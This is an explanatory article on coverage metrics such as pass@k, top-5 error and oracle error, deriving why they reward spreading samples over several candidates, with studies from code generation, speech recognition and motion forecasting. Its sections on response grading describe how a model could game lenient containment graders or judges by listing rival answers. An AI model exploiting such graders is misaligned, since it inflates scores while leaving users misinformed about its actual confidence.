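# Coverage metrics such as pass@k and how they reward hedging over selection

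## What pass@k and other coverage metrics count

A coverage metric scores systems that give more than one answer to each question. A system gets full credit for a question if at least one of its answers is correct, no matter how many others are wrong. Its coverage is the share of questions for which it gets credit. The best-known coverage metric is pass@k (read "pass at k"), which researchers use to test language models on programming and mathematics. The model attempts each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct.

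Coverage measures whether a correct answer appears anywhere in the output. It does not measure selection, which is choosing one answer to submit from several candidates without knowing which is correct. Most people who ask a model a question want a single answer, so a high coverage score does not guarantee a useful system. A system can also raise its coverage by hedging, or spreading its answers over several candidates so that one is likely to be right. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether a common way of training reasoning models improves their first answer while reducing the range of problems they can solve in many tries, and much of that dispute is about what pass@k counts.

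### Sampling, checking and training

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the output is the same every time. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so less likely tokens come up more often. Since every token depends on the ones before it, one unusual draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Each complete response is called a sample. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that two samples from the same programming prompt may differ only in a variable name or may use entirely different algorithms.

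A verifier is a program or model that marks an answer correct or incorrect. For code it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the results against the expected ones. For formal mathematics it is a proof checker such as Lean, and for problems with a numerical answer it can be a plain answer key. A verifier that compares a written response with a reference answer is called a grader, and is often a language model. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes verifiers that are available in real use from those that are not. Unit tests and proof checkers can be available then, so a correct sample can be identified as soon as the model produces it. A set of word problems has an answer key only because somebody wrote it for a test, and a user with a new problem has none. Verifiers can also be wrong (a faulty program may pass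 an incomplete set of tests), so "correct" in a pass@k score means "accepted by the verifier".

Verifiers are also used in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that were rewarded, and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier decides the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of language models, introduced the name. The model writes completions for a set of prompts, a fixed function checks each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to increase its reward, which is 10 for a correct completion and 0 for any other. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, the function compared the final number in the completion with the right answer. Earlier methods relied on human feedback about the model's responses, and the survey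 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats doing without that feedback as RLVR's improvement over them. Because each completion is rewarded on its own, the training raises the chance that a single sample is correct. Researchers call the model before reinforcement learning the base model.

### Defining pass@1 and pass@k

A problem's success rate, p, is the probability that a single sample from a given model at a fixed temperature solves it. Pass@1 is the average of p over all the problems in a benchmark.

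For several attempts it is easiest to work from failure, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, do. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. At least one succeeds in every other case, so for a single problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

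and the benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its problems. In any one run of k samples per problem, the coverage that a researcher counts will vary with luck. Pass@k is its expected value.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems. The paper includes three of those problems on which the 12-billion-parameter Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With ten attempts, at least one success is practically certain on the first problem, and the chance is about 84% on the second and about 5% on the third. With a hundred attempts, the chance on the third rises to 39%.

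Pass@k applies the formula to each problem and then averages the results. The three success rates average about 0.36, and putting that into the formula as if it were one problem's rate would give a pass@10 of nearly 99%, while the true average over the three is 63%. A benchmark's pass@1 is therefore not enough to calculate its pass@k.

Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so pass@k figures are comparable only if the sampling settings are known.

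### Estimating pass@k from a finite number of samples

Nobody knows p exactly. The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and see whether any is correct, but this gives a bare yes or no for each problem and the total jumps about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of samples for each problem (200, for values of k up to 100), counted the number c that passed the tests, and computed

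1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. If fewer than k samples failed, no such group exists and the estimate is 1.

Suppose a model produces n = 10 samples, c = 2 of them are correct, and we want pass@3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.533.

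Putting the observed success rate into the formula for a single problem gives an estimate of pass@3 that is too low on average. For example, two correct samples out of ten suggest that p is about 0.2, which gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. Chen and colleagues attribute this bias to drawing with replacement. The calculation behaves as if we picked three samples from the pool of ten and put each one back before picking the next, so the same failure can turn up more than once. The Codex estimator is right on average because it draws without replacement, and any three distinct samples out of ten independent ones are three independent attempts.

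The example can mislead because the shortcut gave 0.488, which is exactly the true pass@3 if the true p is 0.2. But ten samples will sometimes contain no correct ones and sometimes four, and because the formula is curved, the unlucky runs lower the estimate more than the lucky ones raise it. Averaged over all possible outcomes at p = 0.2, the shortcut gives 0.451, while the Codex estimator gives exactly 0.488. The shortcut's bias shrinks as n grows, so a team that draws more samples can appear to have a better model. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

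The estimator is still the standard one. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, uses it with 256 samples per problem. It requires the n samples to be separate attempts at the whole problem, and Jiang and colleagues show what happens when people use the unit tests of a single attempt as the samples instead. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000. Both programs fail most of their tests, and neither score measures success over repeated attempts.

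### Earlier coverage metrics

Speech recognition researchers used coverage metrics long before language models wrote code. A recogniser can output its N most probable transcriptions, called an n-best list, for slower programs that use more knowledge of grammar and meaning to choose from. *The N-Best Algorithm* (Chow and Schwartz, 1989) noted that this is practical only if the list reliably includes the correct sentence, and measured how often it did. With a weak statistical grammar, 99% of 215 test sentences appeared among the top 24 choices. With no grammar, the correct sentence was missing from the list about 20% of the time. In the paper's sample output, the correct sentence, "Set chart switch resolution to high", is fifth, and the recogniser's first choice is "Set charts which resolution to five".

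The usual figure in this field is the oracle error, the error rate of an all-knowing chooser that always picks the best item from each list. An early comparison with real selection methods is *Combining Knowledge Sources to Reorder N-Best Speech Hypothesis Lists*, a 1994 paper by Rayner, Carter and colleagues, which used 1,001 spoken utterances and lists of ten. The recogniser's first choice was wrong for 33.7% of the sentences. An oracle would have been wrong for only 15.8%, so the lists had a coverage of 84.2%. The team's best selection method was wrong for 29.9%, so it achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

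Speech researchers still report oracle errors, now mostly counted in words. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) reduced the oracle word error rate to 0.18% on that benchmark with very dense sets of alternatives. On another standard test, *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) reports 4.44% for lists of 16 alternatives and 3.53% for lists of 128. Oracle word error gives partial credit for near misses, so only the whole-sentence version is strictly a coverage metric.

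Image recognition adopted a similar rule because its answer key was incomplete. The ImageNet challenge, an annual competition, asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much, so each image had one label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". A program cannot know which of the two the label names. The organisers therefore let each program return five labels and counted it right if any matched. The top-5 error is the share of images on which all five labels were wrong. The organisers found that top-5 and top-1 error ranked the entrants in the same order, and from 2012 they used only top-5.

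Top-5 accuracy allows five guesses because an image may contain several objects, but the extra guesses help just as much when an image contains a single object that the program has failed to identify. For this reason, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) suggests that top-5 accuracy may overestimate performance and hide such failures.

Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), whose paper *SPoC* studied turning line-by-line descriptions of programs into working C++. *SPoC* calls its measure "success rate at B". It is not purely a coverage metric, because the system could compile and run up to B candidate programs against public tests but then had to commit to one final program, which also faced hidden tests. With up to 100 trials, it succeeded on 44.7% of the programs, against about 25% when it used only the most probable translation of each line.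 *SPoC* reports coverage separately, as an "oracle success rate". On test problems unlike those in training, even an unlimited search could have solved at most 55.2% of the programs, because each of the others had at least one line with no correct translation among its 100 candidates.

The Codex paper gave pass@k its present form, in which the score does not depend on the model choosing a final answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples, and they also measured selection without the oracle. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100 samples. Choosing the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, out of the same 100, solved 44.5%. The term "coverage"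 comes from later work by Brown and colleagues, who use it for the fraction of problems that any generated sample solves. They use "precision" for selection, the ability to identify the correct samples.

### Independent samples and lists

Coverage metrics take two forms, which are calculated differently. Pass@k scores k independent samples, so the same wrong answer may well appear several times. Top-5 error and n-best evaluation score a single list of k different answers.

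Someone who names three different faces of a fair die before it is thrown will be right half the time. Three independent random guesses will include the right face in only 1 − (5/6)³ of cases, or about 42%, because they sometimes repeat a face. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k describes the independent guesses. For the list of different faces, the chance of success is the sum of each entry's chance, and whoever writes the list can make sure that every entry adds to that chance.

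### What the average hides

Pass@k gives one score for a whole benchmark, so very different models can have the same score. Of three hypothetical models, Model A always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, Model B solves each problem in 50% of its attempts, and Model C solves each problem in 30% of its attempts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
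| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 75% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| C | 30% | 51% | 83.2% | 97.2% |

A and B have the same pass@1. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the paper by Jiang and colleagues despite its title, uses this same pair to show how the scores of two models with equal pass@1 can diverge as k grows. More attempts don't raise A's score, since its success rates are all 0 or 1, but they raise B's almost to 100%. C is clearly the worst of the three at one attempt, but it overtakes A at two attempts and nearly matches B by ten.

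Which model is better depends on how the samples are used. A programmer who can run ten candidates against a full set of unit tests would do far better with C than with A. Someone who acts on a single answer would get a wrong one from C 70% of the time. A also never fails on the problems it can solve. Neither column of scores shows this advantage, but metrics that give credit only for repeated success would reward it.

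Real models are mixtures of these cases, with success rates spread between 0 and 1. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distribution of success rates near zero determines how pass@k behaves at large k. On any single problem the model can sometimes solve, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But if a benchmark contains many problems with very small success rates, additional attempts solve only a few more of them at a time, and the average rises much more slowly than it would on any one problem. Pass@1 gives almost no information about this part of the distribution, because problems with success rates of 0.001 and 0 add nearly the same amount to it. With a thousand attempts, the model has a 63% chance of solving the first problem and no chance of solving the second.

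## Why spreading guesses maximises a coverage score

Even a small chance of success per attempt can become a large chance of at least one success over many attempts. So when a model's most likely answer may be wrong, sampling less likely candidates as well can raise its pass@k, even though this lowers its pass@1. The best split between candidates depends on k and on how likely each is to be correct, and a short calculation gives it.

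### The best way to sample

Suppose a problem has several candidate answers, exactly one of which is correct. Let p_i, the model's belief in answer i, be the probability that answer i is correct given the information the model can extract from the problem. Among all the problems that the model cannot distinguish from this one, p_i is the share on which answer i is correct.

Let q_i be the probability that a single sample gives answer i. If answer i is the correct one, q_i is the problem's success rate, and the chance that at least one of k samples hits it is 1 − (1 − q_i)^k. Averaging over the answers that might be correct gives

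expected pass@k = Σ p_i (1 − (1 − q_i)^k)

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós et al., 2025) derives the same expression. In this expression, the beliefs are fixed and only the sampling probabilities can change. Strictly speaking, a model hedges when it gives sampling probability to answers other than the most likely one because doing so increases the sum.

To find the best sampling probabilities, consider moving a little weight from one answer to another. Extra weight on answer i raises the score at a rate of k p_i (1 − q_i)^(k−1). If this rate is higher for one answer than for another, moving weight towards the first improves the score. At the best split, then, the rate is the same for every answer that has any weight, which for k of 2 or more means that

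1 − q_i is proportional to p_i^(−1/(k−1))

The constant of proportionality follows from the q_i summing to 1. For k = 1 the rate is p_i, so all the weight goes to the most likely answer.

If a problem has two candidate answers, the first 60% likely to be correct and the second 40%, the best split between them for several values of k is as follows.

| k | Share of samples giving the first answer | pass@k | pass@1 |
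|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 52% |
| 3 | 55.1% | 87.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 51.4% | 99.6% | 50.3% |

A model that always gives the first answer scores 60% at every k. Sampling the two answers almost evenly raises pass@8 by nearly 40 percentage points but lowers pass@1 by nearly 10. A single sample is then hardly more accurate than a coin toss between the two answers, even though the first is more likely to be correct.

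Pass@k strongly favours hedging even when there is very little doubt. If the first answer is 99% likely to be correct and the second 1%, the best split for k = 8 gives the second answer 34% of the samples. Compared with always giving the first answer, this raises pass@8 from 99% to 99.95% and lowers pass@1 from 99% to about 66%. Once a few samples have gone to the first answer, more of them add almost nothing, while trying the second answer covers the remaining 1%. Giving every sample the same answer is never optimal for pass@k if k is at least 2 and the model has any doubt.

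With more than two candidates, some may get no weight. An answer is worth sampling only if its belief p_i exceeds the common value of p_j (1 − q_j)^(k−1) among the answers already in use. Suppose the beliefs are 60%, 30% and 10%. For k = 2, the best model splits its samples two to one between the first two answers and ignores the third. It still ignores the third answer at k = 3 but gives it 11% of the samples at k = 4. A larger k flattens the weights and brings in less likely candidates that got no weight at smaller k.

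In practice nobody knows the full set of beliefs. Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how much weight the top answer should get when only part of the distribution is known. Both bounds fall as the number of samples grows. For example, if the top two beliefs are 50% and 25%, the best weight on the first answer is between 57% and 67% for two samples and between 30% and 52% for eight, however the remaining 25% is divided among other answers.

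### Lists of different answers

In the 60/40 example with k = 2, two independent samples give the same answer 52% of the time, and the second sample then adds no coverage. Listing both answers instead scores 100%.

The best list of k answers contains the k most likely ones. A list's chance of success is the sum of the probabilities the guesser assigns to its answers, so replacing any answer with a more likely one from outside the list raises that chance. Christiansen and Duffy (2012), in *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy*, similarly note that an attacker who knows the probability of each password does best to try them in decreasing order of probability. Merhav and Cohen (2018), in *Universal Randomized Guessing with Application to Asynchronous Decentralized Brute–Force Attacks*, add that this order minimises the expected value of any penalty that never falls as the number of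 guesses rises. One such penalty is 0 if the attacker succeeds within k guesses and 1 otherwise. Minimising its expected value maximises coverage, so the same order is best for every k.

The two forms of coverage metric differ in whether hedging affects the first answer. A ranked list can put the most likely answer first, where it is right 60% of the time, and adding other answers below it doesn't change that. Under pass@k, the k samples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and a user might see any of them. A model therefore can't hedge only in its later samples, and any hedging that raises pass@k also affects the answer a user sees.

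### Guessing until one answer is right

Pass@k fixes the number of attempts in advance. In a related problem, the guesser continues until correct and tries to minimise the average number of guesses. Huleihel, Salamatian and Medard, in *Guessing with limited memory*, study a memoryless guesser, whose every guess is independent of the ones before. A language model that produces separate samples guesses this way. Merhav and Cohen consider attackers in a similar position, who spread their password guesses over many machines because most systems limit the number of queries from one address. The machines may be unable to share records of past guesses, and a full list of candidates may be too long for each machine to store.

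If the correct answer is i, a memoryless guesser needs 1/q_i guesses on average. The quantity to minimise is therefore Σ p_i / q_i, and the same argument about moving weight shows that

q_i is proportional to √p_i

Kumar, Sunny and colleagues (2020), in *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?*, credit this result to Sundaresan and call it surprising that the best distribution to guess from is not the true one. The smallest possible average is (Σ √p_i)².

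If one of ten candidates is 90% likely and the other nine are equally likely, the square-root rule gives the favourite half of the guesses, and the average search takes 3.6 guesses. Guessing in proportion to belief takes 10 on average, the same as guessing evenly, because Σ p_i / p_i is the number of candidates. It is quick when the favourite is right, but it needs an average of 90 guesses to reach any one of the others. A guesser who remembers past guesses and works down a ranked list needs only 1.5 on average.

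In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press derives the square-root rule from a different problem, choosing whom to screen at airports and similar security checkpoints. Press assumes that the authorities have an accurate probability for each person but don't track whom they have already checked. Screening in proportion to those probabilities then does no better than screening at random, because it keeps stopping the same innocent people. Press also considers checks that sometimes fail to recognise the right person. The best sampling strategy then checks harder-to-recognise candidates more often, because one failed check is weak evidence that a candidate is the wrong person.

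In the 60/40 example, the square-root rule gives the first answer 55.1% of the guesses. This is also the best split for pass@3, and the two rules always agree at k = 3 when there are only two candidates. They differ in general because pass@k does not depend on how long a search would have continued after the kth failure, while the average number of guesses includes the full length of every search. Kumar and colleagues also report an extension by Huleihel's team to measures that weight long searches more heavily. The square root then becomes a cube root or a higher root, so the guesses spread out further.

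### Where hedging stops paying

Spreading guesses helps only when the model is in doubt about the answer. If the model can learn the answer to each problem, its belief in that answer is 1, and giving the answer every time scores 100% at every k. On a single problem with a known answer, anything that raises pass@1 also raises pass@k, since 1 − (1 − q)^k increases with q. Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove this and point out that the two can conflict only across several problems. This happens when the model cannot tell the problems apart well enough, so that putting more weight on the answer to one takes weight from the answer to another.

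Their experiments show what happens when doubt remains. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and tested it on 500 others. The model had to state each answer immediately, without any working. The training used the standard cross-entropy loss, which increases the probability of the reference answer. Over four passes through the training data, the test results moved in opposite directions:

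| Passes through the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

The model also grew steadily more confident in its top answers on the test problems, and by the end only a small share of its highly confident answers were correct. On the training problems it could learn the answers, so concentrating on them didn't lower pass@k at any k. It did the same on unfamiliar problems, where it was still unsure, and its repeated samples gave the same wrong answer. Late in the first pass, more training on the easiest problems was already lowering pass@256 on the test set.

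When the same team trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, the conflict nearly disappeared. Pass@1 rose from 4.3% after one pass to 9.9% after five, while pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% after three passes and then slipped only to 60.9%. The model's confidence also grew much less, as the theory would predict. The size of the conflict therefore depends heavily on the task and the training, and we cannot predict it for a given model from the derivation alone. The same expression for expected coverage can also be a training objective that limits confidence, an approach that *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) credits to Chen, Raventós and colleagues.

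### Exploration, diversity and honest probabilities

Researchers often use "exploration" for any spreading of samples. Chen, Raventós and colleagues write that a model with low confidence is willing to "explore or hedge", as if these were the same. In the usual sense, a learner explores when it tries an uncertain option to find out how good it is, then uses the result in later choices. Hedging helps even without any learning. In a pass@k test the samples are independent, so the first attempt can't influence the second. The same spread of samples can serve as exploration during reinforcement learning, where the verifier's marks change the model, and as a hedge when somebody tests the finished model and nothing uses the outcome afterwards.

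Diversity can be useful when more than one answer is correct. A mathematician may want several proofs of one theorem, and a programmer may want to compare two working algorithms. Pass@k gives no credit for this, because a second correct sample does not raise the score. It gives credit for a varied set of wrong answers with one correct answer among them, even if the model has no method and is only trying plausible numbers. Variety from different lines of reasoning can also raise coverage, but the score alone does not show which kind of variety produced it.

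Hedging also misrepresents a model's uncertainty. A model that writes "60% the first answer, 40% the second" gives the user its confidence in each and can still recommend the first. To maximise pass@8 with the same confidence, it would give the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49%. Anyone who read those frequencies as its confidence would conclude that it had almost no preference.

A score for stated probabilities is called a proper scoring rule if a forecaster can expect the best score by stating its true beliefs. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. Its expected value, Σ p_i log q_i, is highest when every q_i equals p_i. Pass@k is not proper if we treat the sampling probabilities as the forecast. With three answers believed 50%, 30% and 20% likely, the best sampling probabilities for k = 2 are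 about 61%, 35% and 3%. In the 60/40 example, the best split at k = 2 matches the beliefs exactly only because there are two answers and two samples. With two answers and k = 8, an answer believed 99% likely should be sampled only 66% of the time. Pass@1 is not proper either, since the best strategy is to give the most likely answer 100% of the time.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove that under the best policy, an answer with more weight is at least as likely to be correct as one with less, so the order of the model's beliefs survives. In principle, somebody who knew k and assumed the model was exactly optimal could even recover the beliefs themselves from the sampling probabilities. But at large k, training on the score provides almost no incentive to keep this order, which is needed to select an answer. In the 60/40 example, splitting the samples exactly evenly erases the preference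 completely but lowers pass@8 by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

### A test in motion forecasting

Self-driving software has to predict where nearby cars and pedestrians will go. A driver approaching a junction may turn or go straight, and a model that must predict a single path may predict an average of the two that nobody would drive. Researchers therefore let models predict several paths and measured the error of the one closest to the path actually taken. Like oracle word error, this measure gives partial credit for near misses, but one good guess is still enough for a good score, and bad guesses don't worsen it.

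Many teams used this best-of-several error for training as well as testing, under the name "variety loss". Thiede and Brahma (2019) proved in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that, with many samples, the best model under this loss has a probability density approximately proportional to the square root of the true density. It therefore predicts unlikely paths too often and likely ones too rarely.

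In their proof, Thiede and Brahma divide a line into small bins. If a model draws N samples and places a share q_i of its probability in bin i, about N q_i samples fall there, and the distance from a true point in that bin to the nearest sample is roughly proportional to 1/(N q_i). The expected error is then proportional to Σ p_i / q_i, where p_i is the true probability of each bin. This is the same sum as in the memoryless guesser's problem, so it has the same square-root solution.

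The proof covers one dimension. Thiede and Brahma say that it extends to other dimensions as long as the distance to the nearest sample shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but when samples fill a plane, that distance shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√N. Repeating the calculation with that rate gives the true density to the power of 2/3 instead of 1/2, which is a milder distortion. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than the exact power.

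They then checked the result numerically. In the simplest test, they took 50,000 points from a bell curve, drew 256 guesses at a time from flatter or sharper versions of the same curve, and measured the distance from each point to the closest guess. This error was smallest, to the precision of their search, when the guesses came from the version proportional to the square root of the original. In ten dimensions, the best power to raise the curve to was close to one half even for small numbers of guesses. This surprised them, and the one-dimensional proof does not explain it. They also trained a small neural network on artificial data with the variety loss. When they squared its output distribution to undo the square root, a standard measure of its distance from the true distribution fell from 0.128 to 0.019.

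For real traffic, they used 45 minutes of recordings from a half-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in the United States. They trained a model with 100 samples per vehicle, raised its predicted distribution to various powers, and looked for the power that made the vehicles' actual positions most likely. If the effect were purely a square root, the best power would be 2. The best powers for three successive time steps, reaching 4.8 seconds ahead, were 1.88, 2.12 and 2.12, and the best single power for all three was 2.00. The correction also improved the likelihood on held-out recordings.

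The results for pedestrians were less clear. Thiede and Brahma applied the correction to Social-GAN, a model whose training combined the variety loss with a second objective that does favour the true distribution. On one dataset of 489 walking paths, the best powers were 2.50 for the first time step and 1.63 for the second, and both improved the likelihood. Sharpening the predictions did not help from the third step on, or on harder pedestrian datasets, probably because the model had not learned the distribution well enough. The evidence for an exact square root in real data comes mostly from one highway dataset, though that dataset and the walking paths both show that predictions trained this way can be too spread out.

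A distorted distribution matters to a car that plans its route using the probability of where people will be at a given moment. It also matters for comparing models, because the best-of-several error favours the model with the less sharp distribution, especially if only one of the two was trained on that error. Thiede and Brahma recommended reporting the likelihood of the true positions alongside this error. *A Novel Graph based Trajectory Predictor with Pseudo Oracle* (2020) still used the variety loss to fit the best path while keeping the outputs diverse, with 20 paths per pedestrian, the same number as Social-GAN.

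Other forecasting scores require a confidence for each path and penalise misplaced confidence. The Argoverse benchmark's brier-minFDE takes the distance between the true end point and the closest predicted end point, then adds (1 − c)², where c is the confidence attached to that closest path. A model that hedges by spreading its confidence evenly over six paths receives a penalty of 0.69 every time. The penalty is still not a proper scoring rule, because it ignores the confidence placed on the other paths, which a full Brier score would also penalise. If the confidences add up to 1, the expected penalty is Σ p_i (1 − c_i)², where p_i is the probability that path i is the closest. Minimising this is the same problem as maximising pass@2. A forecaster whose true probabilities for three paths are 50%, 30% and 20% would minimise the expected penalty by reporting 61%, 35% and 3%.

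Waymo's motion-prediction benchmark uses mean average precision (mAP), a measure from object detection. It sorts the predicted paths by confidence and counts at most one path per road user as a hit. Any further path is a false alarm, which lowers the score more if its confidence is high. To score well, a model must therefore rank its guesses, which the plain best-of-several error doesn't require. But only the order of the confidences affects mAP, so a model's probabilities can be far too high or too low without changing its score.

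## Responses that contain several answers

Pass@k and top-5 error allow several answers by design. A test that asks for one answer can accidentally become a coverage metric if its grader accepts any response that contains the reference answer. A model that is unsure whether a treaty dates from 1647, 1648 or 1649 can then list all three years and get full credit, although the person who asked still doesn't know which year is right.

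### Four grading rules

Containment, also called cover exact match, marks a response correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it as a string. It takes little compute and works for models that answer in full sentences. But the rest of the response doesn't affect the score, so a list of rival answers passes if it includes the right one, and "not Paris" passes if the reference answer is "Paris".

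Exact match requires the whole response to equal the reference answer, apart from details such as capitalization and punctuation. A response that lists several different answers therefore fails, even if one of them is correct. A correct response with a few extra words, such as "city of Paris" when the reference is "Paris", also fails.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the response + words in the reference answer)

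F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the response's words that belong to the reference answer, and recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. If the reference answer is "Paris", the response "City of Paris" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.5. Extra words lower the score but don't reduce it to zero.

A language-model judge grades a response using the question and the reference answer. It can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, and its treatment of lists depends on its prompt. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) used GPT-4o as a judge, with a very lenient prompt designed to handle wordy responses. The judge had to give full credit if "ANY part" of a response agreed with the reference answer. It could mark a response incorrect only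 if the response matched a particular wrong answer supplied with the question or directly contradicted the right one. A list that included the right answer and avoided the supplied wrong one would probably pass.

Two of the study's authors graded 235 responses by the same criteria as the judge, GPT-4o, which agreed with them on 90.2% and 86.0% of the responses. GPT-4o therefore applied the criteria much as people did, but the agreement doesn't show whether the criteria were good, because the people were using them too.

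The leniency probably has little effect on the study's main finding, that training models to sound warmer raised their error rate by about 7.4 percentage points. The models were not trained against this judge, so its leniency did not teach them to list several answers, and the same rule applied to the warm models and the originals. The leniency could still distort the comparison if one group gave more candidate answers per response. The warm models wrote shorter responses (734 characters on average, against 877 for the originals), and longer responses had slightly fewer errors, but with length held constant, the warm models' error rate was still about 7 points higher.

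### An example with three candidates

Suppose a question has three possible one-word answers, which the model believes are 50%, 30% and 20% likely to be correct. The model can write the most likely answer, the top two, or all three. The expected scores are as follows.

| Grading rule | One answer | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Exact match | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
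| Token F1 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.5 |
| Judge that credits any correct part | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Judge that grades only the answer the response settles on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a response is graded correct whenever it contains the right answer, each extra answer that might be right raises the expected score. To maximize pass@k, a model has to balance its sampling probability between candidates, but under this containment rule it can list them all unless response length is limited.

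Token F1 still rewards listing two answers. A list of m one-word answers that includes the right one scores 2/(m + 1), so two answers score 2/3 with probability 0.8, for an expected score of 0.533. Adding a second answer raises the expected score when it is more than half as likely as the first, because 2(p₁ + p₂)/3 exceeds p₁ exactly when p₂ exceeds p₁/2. More generally, adding an answer to a list of m raises the expected score if its probability is greater than S/(m + 1), where S is the total probability of the answers already listed. The third answer in the example has a probability of 20%, below the 26.7% it would need to exceed.

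The less a model knows, the more answers it must list to maximize its expected score. With ten equally likely candidates, naming one scores 0.10 on average and naming all ten scores 0.18. The incentive is weak, though, and it depends on listing the answers with no other words. If the model in the earlier example writes "or" between its top two answers, the response has three words and its expected score falls to 0.4.

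The last row of the table assumes that the response mentions the extra candidates but settles on the most likely one. Mentioning the others doesn't affect the model's score, so it can tell the user about them. If it doesn't settle on any answer, it gets no credit.

### SimpleQA and the commit rule

SimpleQA is an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) describes its grader, a prompted ChatGPT model that marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. The grader marks a response incorrect if it names both Virgil van Dijk and Weghorst, even if the model gives Weghorst first and adds that it thinks van Dijk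 scored but isn't sure.

The 2024 prompt allows a model to express doubt. Asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model may answer that most people would say Malia and Sasha but that it would have to check. The prompt forbids incorrect information alongside the right answer, so a response that offers three different pairs of names, one of them right, counts as incorrect. This rule deters lists as firmly as exact match does while tolerating harmless extra words. However, a model may lose credit for naming a wrong candidate even if it then chooses the right one.

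Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, revised the grading prompt for a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. To find the old grader's weak points, they had it mark responses from several models ten times each at a high temperature, then read the responses on which the marks disagreed most. These included soft refusals and hedges, where the marks differed on whether the model had attempted the question.

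Under the revised prompt, a response may mention several candidates, and the judge grades the one it eventually commits to as more likely. A response that never commits counts as not attempted. Haas and colleagues say they wanted "iterating various possible guesses (one of which may be correct)" to bring no benefit and to be graded the same way every time.

The revision is in one respect milder than the original. The response with three pairs of names, which was an example of an incorrect answer in 2024, is now an example of one not attempted. This matters because SimpleQA's headline measure is an F-score calculated from the numbers of correct (c), incorrect (i) and unattempted (n) questions:

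F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

An incorrect answer adds 2 to the denominator and an unattempted question adds 1. A list that doesn't commit to one answer used to lower the score as much as a wrong answer. Under the new rule, it earns no credit but lowers the score only as much as "I don't know". That seems reasonable, since a user can learn something from an honest list of possibilities and is less likely to be misled by it than by a confident error.

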